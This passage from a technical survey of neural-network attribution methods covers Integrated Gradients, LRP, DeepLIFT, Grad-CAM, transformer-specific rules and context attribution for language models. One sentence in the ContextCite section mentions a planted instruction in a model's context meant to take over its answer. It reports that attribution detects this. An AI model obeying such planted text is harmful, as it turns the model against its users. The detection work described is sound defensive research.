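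*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) repairs this claim by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can then rescale every feature that differs from its reference so that it runs from 0 to 1. These features now have equal values, so symmetry preservation requires the path to be a straight line. The forum post *Interpretability* makes the related argument that only Integrated Gradients is consistent under changes of coordinates, but its proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem without the additional axiom.

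Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also single out Integrated Gradients without first restricting the choice to path methods. One characterisation replaces symmetry preservation with proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the features' sum and the reference is 0. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Another uses symmetric monotonicity, a condition that Young had applied to cost sharing in 1985. The third starts with a rule that divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents, then adds a continuity condition to extend the rule to other smooth functions.

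These theorems show which assumptions lead to Integrated Gradients, but they don't show that it is better than the Shapley value. Someone has a reason to choose Integrated Gradients if they think recent payments deserve more credit because of the square, but not if they care only about what happens when features are present or absent.

The theorems also have to be applied carefully to networks whose slopes jump. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients is undefined because the slopes don't exist where the two features are equal, which is the whole line between the reference and the input. Replacing the sharp corner with a smooth approximation gives each feature 1/2. For min(x1, x2), the attributions are defined at (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), but all the credit goes to x1 at the first input and to x2 at the second. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that attributions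 can jump like this in networks with ReLU or max functions, but not in networks whose slopes change at a limited rate.

### The reference and the black-pixel problem

Changing the reference changes both the total to explain and the line along which Integrated Gradients averages the slopes. With the busy card (0, 1, 0) as the reference, it returns the same attributions as the linear rule, (2, 0, 6), because recent payments don't change along the line.

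The same thing happens in images. With the usual black reference, as with a black fill, black pixels receive 0 because the factor xi − ri is 0. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black feathers receive 0 even if the classifier recognises the bird by them. With a white reference, white pixels receive 0 instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", but using it as the reference would introduce traces of the microscope into the attributions. Neither a black image nor random noise contains signal, though they mention that black may produce cleaner pictures of edges. That is a reason to prefer black for display, but it isn't evidence that black represents the absence of signal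 more accurately.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" replaces each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a vector of zeros can plausibly represent a word with no importance.

### Averaging over references

A simple remedy for the black-pixel problem is to compute the attributions once with a black reference and once with a white one and average them, as a TensorFlow tutorial does. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, instead averages over references drawn from the training data. They argue that plain black and white images are themselves off-distribution. The formula is

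φi = E[ (xi − ri) · ∂f/∂xi ( r + α·(x − r) ) ],

where r is a random training input and α a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample draws one r and one α, so averaging over many references need not take more gradients than a single reference does. The attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the references, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that suitably adapted versions of the other axioms hold too.

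Black pixels can now receive credit because they differ from the corresponding pixels in most references. But the off-distribution problem partly remains, because the average still includes gradients at blends of two real photographs, which look like double exposures.

Averaging also doesn't remove the need to choose a reference. If the bank considers the quiet card and the busy card equally suitable, the average of (2, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 6) is (2, 2, 4). Recent payments rank first with one reference, last with the other, and tie for last with payment size in the average. The average explains the prediction relative to a mixture of cards, which may not be the comparison the cardholder asked for. Using the average card, (0, 0.5, 0), as a single reference gives a different attribution, (2, 2.5, 3.5).

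Sarpong and Commey call the same averaging GradientSHAP and describe it as a way to estimate Shapley values. This can mislead, because the result generally isn't the Shapley value of the earlier sections. With (0, 0, 0) as the only reference, GradientSHAP converges to (2, 4, 2), while the Shapley values are (2, 3, 3). It estimates the Aumann–Shapley value, the version from cost sharing on which Integrated Gradients relies. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) instead group Expected Gradients with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, since these methods differ mainly in the reference and in the points over which they average the gradient.

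### Other paths

Xu and colleagues keep a single starting point but change the path. They start from a heavily blurred version of the image and gradually remove the blur, which avoids introducing information from a separate reference. A black pixel surrounded by lighter ones is lighter in the blurred image, so it changes along the path and can receive credit. But a pixel may become lighter and then darker again as the blur decreases, so the path need not be monotone, and non-decreasing positivity can fail.

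*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) addresses noise that accumulates along the straight-line path. It uses a path that adapts to the model, at each step changing the features whose gradients are currently smallest in absolute value, to avoid regions where the gradient is large for reasons unrelated to the prediction. The paper proves that this path preserves symmetry, so symmetry alone is no reason to prefer the straight line.

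With an adaptive path, however, a small change to the model can greatly change the attribution. Suppose we add the term 0.01·x3 to the fraud model's score. At the reference, recent payments have a slope of 0 and distance has a slope of 0.01, so the rule moves recent payments first. Distance moves last and gets credit for the entire joint effect, and the attribution is (2, 0, 6.01). If we add 0.01·x2 instead, distance moves first, and the attribution is (2, 6.01, 0). A change of a hundredth of a point in the score shifts 6 points of credit from one feature to the other. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 4, 2.01) in the first case and (2, 4.01, 2) in the second.

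The example also shows that the adaptive rule violates linearity, because the two added terms should change the attributions by only 0.01 each. Less noise in the map may still justify this violation for an image with thousands of pixels, where nobody reads the individual numbers. But a bank that reports three numbers to a customer would have trouble defending them.

### Evidence from applications

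The clearest evidence that gradient attributions can be useful comes from cases where someone investigated them further. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type had to contribute equally. They could confirm this design flaw without relying on the attributions that led them to it.

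"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also reports that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, the edges of lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. The paper takes this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. This is plausible, but the black reference image could also affect the signs, since a different reference can reverse whether a pixel gets brighter or darker between the reference and the photograph.

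In other studies, the attributions are themselves the result. Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, trained a network to detect places where fast solar wind runs into slower wind, using 11 measurements from a spacecraft. Integrated Gradients assigned 24.3% of the total attribution to proton density and 21.6% to magnetic field strength. Two measures of sideways flow together received 13–17%, and the researchers interpret this flow as a consistent but neglected sign of these regions. They left out one velocity component because it was almost identical to the overall speed and could have diluted the attributions, so the percentages depend partly on which measurements they included.

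Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also agree in practice, even though they divide joint effects differently. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP on a network that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant. For most faults, the two methods identified the same variables. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, for example, these were the reactor temperature, the cooling water temperature and the cooling valve.

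The methods differed noticeably on four faults. When the composition of one feed stream varied at random, Integrated Gradients emphasised the reactor's cooling system, while SHAP emphasised the compressor and the separator's cooling. Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative because the variables it emphasised had deviated further from normal operation. But a fault can make a variable deviate without the network relying on that variable, so the comparison can't establish which attribution describes the network better.

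## How is a score traced back through the layers of a network?

Propagation methods start with the score at the output and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Unlike Integrated Gradients, which depends only on the function that a network computes, they also use the network's intermediate values. Most take a single backward pass, as computing a gradient does, and they differ mainly in the rule they apply at each layer.

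### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to compute the contributions of single pixels to an image classifier's prediction, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts. Each unit j in a network forms a weighted sum zj of the activations ai below it, and usually applies a ReLU. The relevance Rj is the part of the score that has reached unit j on the way back. LRP divides it among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to the sum:

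Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj)·Rj.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), f = h1 + 2·h2.

At (2, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the score is 5. The score gets 3 from h1 and 2 from h2, so these are their relevances. The value of h1 is 2 from x1 plus 1 from x2, and its relevance of 3 splits the same way. The value of h2 is 2 from x1 plus −1 from x2. Its relevance is twice its value, so x1 receives 4 and x2 receives −2.

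| Hidden unit | Relevance | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The relevances add up to 5 in every layer, a property called conservation. At the input layer, conservation is equivalent to completeness with a reference score of 0.

Gradient times input gives the same answer. The slopes at (2, 1) are 3 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and −1. The two methods agree because an active unit without a bias has an activation equal to its weighted sum. If its relevance is its activation times its slope, zj cancels in the formula, and the relevance of each unit below is also its activation times its slope. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases. Doubling all the inputs to such a network exactly doubles the score, so gradient times input is complete there, though not in the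 fraud model.

### Biases and stabilising rules

Suppose h2 has a bias of 1, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1). At (2, 1) the score is now 7, and h2 has a relevance of 4. If the bias keeps its share, the inputs still receive 6 and −1, as under gradient times input, and the bias receives the other 2. According to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit, so they count its relevance as conserved.

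An analyst who wants the inputs to account for all 7 points can split the bias's share equally between them, which gives (7, 0), or leave the bias out of zj, which gives (10, −3). Neither result matches gradient times input. Leaving out the bias can also produce very large scores. At (2, 1.99), the inputs' contributions to h2 almost cancel, so dividing by their sum, 0.01, turns 2.02 points of relevance into 404 and −402.

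The ε-rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator to prevent division by zero. The constant absorbs some relevance, especially at units whose inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1 at both hidden units of the original network, a much larger value than is normally used, h1 loses a quarter of its relevance and h2 loses half. The attribution becomes (3.5, −0.25).

The γ-rule reduces noise by increasing each positive weight w to (1 + γ)·w. With γ = 1 at the hidden units, the original network's attribution is (4.67, 0.33). The contributions still add up to 5, but x2's is now positive, even though setting x2 to 0 would raise the score to 6. A less noisy map can therefore give a feature's effect the wrong sign.

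### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit changes. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio

m = change in the unit's output / change in its weighted sum.

This avoids the saturation problem. In the earlier example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 lowers the weighted sum from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so m is 1/2. The contribution of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1, whereas gradient times input gave 0. DeepLIFT also satisfies completeness. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses DeepLIFT's term for this property, summation-to-delta.

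The ratio m is the ReLU's average slope as its weighted sum moves in a straight line. Rescale therefore gives the same result as Integrated Gradients in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes from separate layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes, so the results can differ. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods converge when the input is close to the reference.

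DeepLIFT has an optional rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), with reference (0, 0), the ReLU's output is 0 at both points, so Rescale gives x1 all the credit, as Integrated Gradients did. RevealCancel averages the effect of adding the positive contribution before and after the negative one. Inside the ReLU, x1's contribution of 1 raises the output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second. Each feature's final attribution is 1/2, which is also its Shapley value.

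Rules that use intermediate values can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that differ only in the arrangement of their ReLUs, such as

A = ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)),
B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

Networks A and B compute the same function, which is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (3, 1). Rescale gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. Integrated Gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance, gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

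### Guided backpropagation

An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU whose weighted sum is negative, because small changes to that sum don't affect the ReLU's output. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed, also blocks every negative signal passing back through a ReLU.

Guided backpropagation discards evidence against a class. If the score in the two-unit network is h1 − 2·h2, the gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, 3). Guided backpropagation blocks the −2 at h2 and returns (1, 1). It also returns (1, 1) for a class with the score h1 − 5·h2, although h2 counts much more heavily against that class.

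Deng and colleagues report a proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation only recovers the input image and does not reflect the network's decision process. Its images can still look like good explanations because they are sharp and have clear outlines. Random filters illustrate how the method can recover the input. Those that respond positively to an image patch slightly resemble it, so adding them together with positive weights reproduces the patch, whichever class the score is for. An ordinary gradient mixes positive and negative weights, so the resemblances tend to cancel. Guided backpropagation also does badly in tests that randomise a network's parameters.

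### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) traces a score back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. This layer produces feature maps, each a grid of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. CAM requires a network that averages each feature map and passes the averages to a linear classifier. Because both steps are linear, the score, apart from its bias, is a sum of contributions from each position, and CAM displays these contributions.

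Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, extends this to other convolutional networks:

1. Run the network and record the feature maps Ak of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit f with respect to every value in these maps.
3. Average the gradient over the Z positions of each map to obtain its weight, αk = (1/Z)·Σ ∂f/∂Ak(i, j).
4. Add the weighted maps and set negative values to 0: L(i, j) = ReLU( Σk αk·Ak(i, j) ).
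5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In a network built for CAM, αk is proportional to the classifier's weight, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from scale and negative values.

The map is coarse. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid makes the map look smooth but adds no detail. A cell's activation can also depend on pixels well outside its square. In a photograph of several dogs, the map often covers a single dog, or just its head.

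Setting negative values to 0 removes evidence against the class, and the remaining values don't add up to the score. Averaging the gradient also loses information about position. Suppose a layer has one feature map with two cells, and the score is the left cell minus the right. With activations of 3 and 1, the score is 2, but the average gradient is 0, so the heatmap is blank. A later variant, LayerCAM, keeps the positive gradient at each position and would highlight the left cell.

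Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map. The class evidence is still as coarse as in Grad-CAM, and the fine outlines come from guided backpropagation, which mainly recovers the image.

### What breaks in transformers

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates it in attention layers. For each token, an attention layer adds up "value" vectors from other tokens, multiplied by attention weights. The weights come from a softmax over products of "query" and "key" vectors. The network computes all of these vectors from the input, so the attention weights and the values they multiply both depend on it, and LRP's rule for fixed weights does not apply.

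If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2. Scoring each factor with the other held fixed gives both of them 2, so the scores add up to 4, twice the product. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. A token that affects the output only by changing the attention weights therefore receives no relevance. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance to each factor and passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

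The softmax needs its own rule because it returns nonzero weights even when all its inputs are 0. AttnLRP assigns this default behaviour to a bias. Let ti be the softmax's inputs, si its outputs and Ri the relevance that reaches each output. The relevance passed to input i is

ti·( Ri − si·Σ Rj ).

Some earlier methods forced all the relevance back onto the inputs. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, this made relevances grow to about 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

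One weakness of AttnLRP's softmax rule is that adding the same number to every input can change the relevances, even though the softmax's output stays the same. For example, if a softmax has two outputs with relevances of 1 and 0, inputs of (0, 0) both receive a relevance of 0. Inputs of (10, 10) receive 5 and −5.

Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector barely changes the output. Gradient times input therefore sums to almost 0, and the bias absorbs nearly all the relevance. To avoid this, CP-LRP and AttnLRP treat the scaling factor as a constant, which lets the relevance pass through unchanged.

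The scores also depend on how the method is implemented. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP code for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them.

### The order of multiplication

AttnLRP splits a product equally between its factors, so the result depends on how the program groups them. For example, the joint term 6·x2²·x3 in the fraud score can be grouped in several ways.

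| Calculation | Attribution for the flagged payment |
|---|---|
| x2·x2·x3 in one step | (2, 4, 2) |
| (x2·x2)·x3 | (2, 3, 3) |
| x2·(x2·x3) | (2, 4.5, 1.5) |

The first result matches Integrated Gradients and the second matches the Shapley value. A programmer can choose any of these groupings without changing the model's behaviour. It is therefore hard to see why the choice should affect the bank's explanation, though a defender of LRP could argue that an explanation of a computation should depend on its steps.

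*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) reports the same problem in trained networks. It compares two simplified attention networks that have no softmax, share the same weights, and differ only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while Integrated Gradients and occlusion each gave both networks identical attributions.

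### Measured gains and costs

Achtibat and colleagues compared attribution methods by removing features from the most relevant to the least, and then in the opposite order. The score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two score curves, where larger is better.

| Method | Images (ViT-B-16) | Film reviews (LLaMa 2-7b) | Wikipedia (LLaMa 2-7b) |
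|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, most of AttnLRP's improvement over standard CP-LRP comes from the γ-rule, which needs tuning, rather than from the new treatment of attention. On text, AttnLRP's own rules make a clear difference. Integrated Gradients may be at a disadvantage because it used only 20 steps, the fewest that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

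The largest gain was on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes tokens through different subnetworks. On questions the model answered correctly, the token AttnLRP ranked as most relevant lay within the marked answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. This test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

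An LRP attribution takes about as much computation as one backward pass, however long the text is, while removing tokens one at a time requires a separate run for each token. The drawback is memory, because the backward pass uses the activations of every layer. Recomputing some activations instead of storing them all makes memory grow only with roughly the square root of the number of layers, but requires a second forward pass.

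You et al. got less favourable results for AttnLRP when they compared attributions with occlusion on BERT, an older language model. For short film-review sentences, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off AttnLRP's softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. However, occlusion misses redundant features and counts joint effects more than once, so agreement with it doesn't establish that CP-LRP divides credit better. In removal tests on the short sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better.

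### Newer propagation rules

AttnLRP takes the tokens as its inputs and ignores their positions, which a transformer encodes separately. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this breaks conservation when the network adds a position vector to each token's vector. PA-LRP, the method it proposes, divides the relevance between the two vectors. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and PA-LRP assigns relevance to these rotations too. The paper reports better results than AttnLRP on text and images with a similar amount of computation. But PA-LRP's last step adds up only the positive contributions for each token, so the final map isn't complete even though the earlier rules conserve relevance.

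Research on vision transformers also still uses the simpler approach. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method that fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors and propagates relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does.

Two papers make these rules easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of LRP by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, so ordinary backpropagation software needs only small changes at certain layers. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of elementary operations that this software already records, so it doesn't need separate rules for each architecture. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP's rules for component attribution, which finds the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour.

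In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) pass a vector representing the predicted token back through the network, and combine the paths through queries, keys and values with adjustable weights. The method takes one forward and one backward pass. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring the probability of the correct next token when only the highest-ranked tokens were kept, and subtracting its probability when those tokens were removed.

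| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best attention-weight baseline | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 28.1 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 74.8 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| Film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 |

The advantage is large on two tasks and small on the questions. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, although the new method uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax and loses completeness as a result.

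## How are attributions computed for language models?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Given a prompt, it assigns each token a probability of coming next. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Methods for explaining classifiers, such as occlusion and AttnLRP, can therefore explain the prediction of any single token. The features are usually the prompt's tokens, or its sentences if the prompt is long.

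The score is usually the chosen token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the ambiguity that affects single logits. Log-probabilities also add up over an answer:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens).

To explain a whole answer, most methods keep its wording fixed, alter the prompt and record how this sum changes. The result measures support for that wording only. If the original answer was "The capital is Paris" and removing a sentence from the prompt makes the model more likely to write "It is Paris" instead, the score falls even though the answer is the same.

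### Removing words from a short prompt

Suppose a prompt asks whether the review "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive or negative, and the model answers "positive". The table shows, with illustrative numbers, what could happen when we delete words.

| Review in the prompt | Probability of "positive" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| Her acting fails to impress | 0.05 | −3.0 |
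| Her acting never to impress | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| Her acting to impress | 0.67 | −0.4 |

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a sentence containing "never" and "fails" to show that methods with one number per feature miss the double negative. Added alone, "never" lowers the score by 1.9 and "fails" lowers it by 2.6. Together they raise it by 0.3, because an interaction of 4.8 outweighs their separate effects. Occlusion gives "never" 2.9 and "fails" 2.2, which add up to far more than 0.3. Their Shapley values, 0.5 and −0.2, add up correctly but hide how the words combine.

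Some of the shortened reviews are ungrammatical, so the model's scores for them may be unreliable. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over all the tokens that could fill the gap. The attribution of prompt token i is

Ai = log [ p(answer | prompt) / p(answer | prompt with token i unknown) ].

The denominator is the weighted average

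Σ p(answer | prompt with w in position i) · p(w | rest of the prompt),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A language model predicts from left to right, so it doesn't directly provide the probability of w given the text on both sides. Shilpika and colleagues obtain it from Bayes' rule. They divide the probability of the whole prompt with w in the gap by the sum of these probabilities over all tokens.

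This is occlusion with a conditional average, using the language model itself as the model of the data. It therefore assigns small attributions to predictable words. Suppose "never" has a probability of 0.75 given the rest of the prompt, and any other word there would reduce the probability of "positive" to 0.05. The denominator is 0.69, so the attribution of "never" is 0.27 instead of 2.9. In general, a token's attribution can't exceed −log p(token | rest of the prompt), however strongly the answer depends on it.

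Computing the sum directly also requires running the model for every vocabulary token at every prompt position. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated eight models on seven prompts, which is too few to establish how reliable the rankings are. They also calculated the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across candidates for the missing token. When entropy is low, a small attribution may only mean that the token was predictable.

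### Finding the sentences that led to an answer

When a prompt contains long documents, readers usually want to know which sentences led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes finding these sentences from finding sentences that support the statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, that sentence led to the claim but doesn't support it.

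ContextCite uses a regression like LIME's:

1. Split the context into sentences and draw random masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2.
2. For each mask, delete the other sentences and compute the probability p of the original answer. To explain only one statement, compute its probability given the answer up to that point.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
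4. Fit a linear model with the lasso and use its coefficients as the attribution.

All masks have equal weight, so without the lasso's penalty and with enough masks, the coefficients would be Banzhaf values. The penalty allows ContextCite to use fewer masks than there are sentences. For one question about Antarctic weather, with a context of 98 sentences, it used 32 masks. In general, 32 scores can't determine 98 coefficients, but here two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both changed the score by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

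Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, using answers generated by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. They also checked whether the attributions predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and occlusion. No method can beat occlusion at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most, but occlusion needs a separate run for every sentence.

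The attributions also had practical uses. When the context contained a planted instruction meant to take over the answer, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. Asking Llama-3-8B again with only the highest-ranked sentences improved its answers on both question-answering datasets in that experiment. Both uses require only a correct ranking, not accurate shares of the score.

### Interactions among many features

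A linear surrogate can't represent "never fails", or an answer that requires two documents together. Earlier interaction methods check every pair or triple and become impractical beyond about 20 features. SPEX can handle around 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large. It writes the score of a mask m as

v(m) = Σ F(T)·(−1)^(number of features in T that m keeps),

where the sum runs over all sets of features T. For the review, the coefficient F is 1.2 for the pair "never" and "fails", but only −0.25 for "never" and 0.1 for "fails". The pair stands out because the score depends mainly on whether the two words appear together.

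With n features there are 2^n coefficients, so SPEX can't compute them all. It chooses masks whose scores reveal the sums of 256 groups of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with selected features switched between kept and removed. A coefficient's sign changes if an odd number of the features in its set were switched, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the set even if noise flips a few signs.

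Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with a small classifier on film reviews and with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two question-answering datasets. They measured how well each method's surrogate predicted the scores of 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to about 20%. For one question with a 128-sentence context, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

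Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative contributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits this explanation, but it doesn't show where the model learned the response.

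SPEX needs many model runs, roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features according to its formula with the published settings. It can also fail if there are many important interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports using a tenth as many runs by exploiting the further regularity that large interactions usually come with effects from smaller subsets of the same features. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees to the masked scores and extracts the interactions from the trees. In the review, keeping "never" raises the score by 0.5 on average, so a tree can split on "never" first and then on "fails". If neither word had an average effect, splitting on either one first would not improve the fit of a tree that grows one split at a time.

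On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs 20% better than methods without interactions. The features it selected also influenced the output over 20% more.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) instead trains two smaller networks on a model's prompts and responses. The first, a surrogate, returns a number called an energy, which should be low when a prompt and a response belong together. It learns to tell the model's responses from those of people and other models, and to tell matching pieces of prompts and responses from mismatched ones.

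The second network, the interpreter, receives a prompt, a response and a chosen part of that response. It gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and its training minimises

energy(selected sentences, chosen part) − energy(remaining sentences, chosen part) + λ·(total weight).

Like Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, it is trained to select a small set of input features that is sufficient for the prediction and omits nothing important. After training, it needs no further calls to the language model.

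Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report competitive attribution quality. But sentences can belong together without one having caused the other. If the prompt mentions that Paris is the capital of France and the answer is "Paris", the surrogate may give the pair a low energy even if the model would have answered "Paris" without that sentence. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, not causal. An optional training step comes closer to a causal test by sending masked prompts to the language model and updating the surrogate with the new responses. They found this step unnecessary on standard benchmarks but useful for large deployments.

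### Influence that passes through intermediate text

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and these steps can hide the prompt's influence. Suppose the prompt is "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". To explain the last step, occlusion removes the sentence about the boxes but keeps the model's own text. That text still contains the 12, so the score hardly falls and the boxes seem unimportant.

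Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, which also measures how generated sentences influence later ones. CAGE works as follows:

1. Use any attribution method to explain each generated sentence by all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences.
2. Set negative attributions to 0 and divide the rest by their total, so that each generated sentence has influences that add up to 1.
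3. For the sentence to be explained, multiply the influences along every path back to the prompt and add the results for each prompt sentence.

Suppose the first step depends entirely on the sentence about the boxes, and the last step has these illustrative influences.

| Source | Direct influence on the last step | Influence traced to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens" | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 |
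| "She gives away 5" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | passed back to the boxes |

A method that reports only direct influence from the prompt would rank the gift four times as high as the boxes. CAGE ranks the boxes first. For longer answers, if A is the matrix of direct influences, the influence over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A·(I − A)⁻¹.

The series has finitely many nonzero terms because text can influence only what comes after it.

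The calculation relies on strong assumptions. A sentence that argues against the answer receives 0, so the graph can't show opposing evidence. Because the influences always add up to 1, CAGE assigns the prompt a total influence of 1 even when the model answers from memory. It also assumes that a later step uses all the influences on an earlier one in equal proportion, though the later step might use only the number 12 and not the words around it. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative values or dropping the normalisation made the attributions substantially less faithful in their tests.

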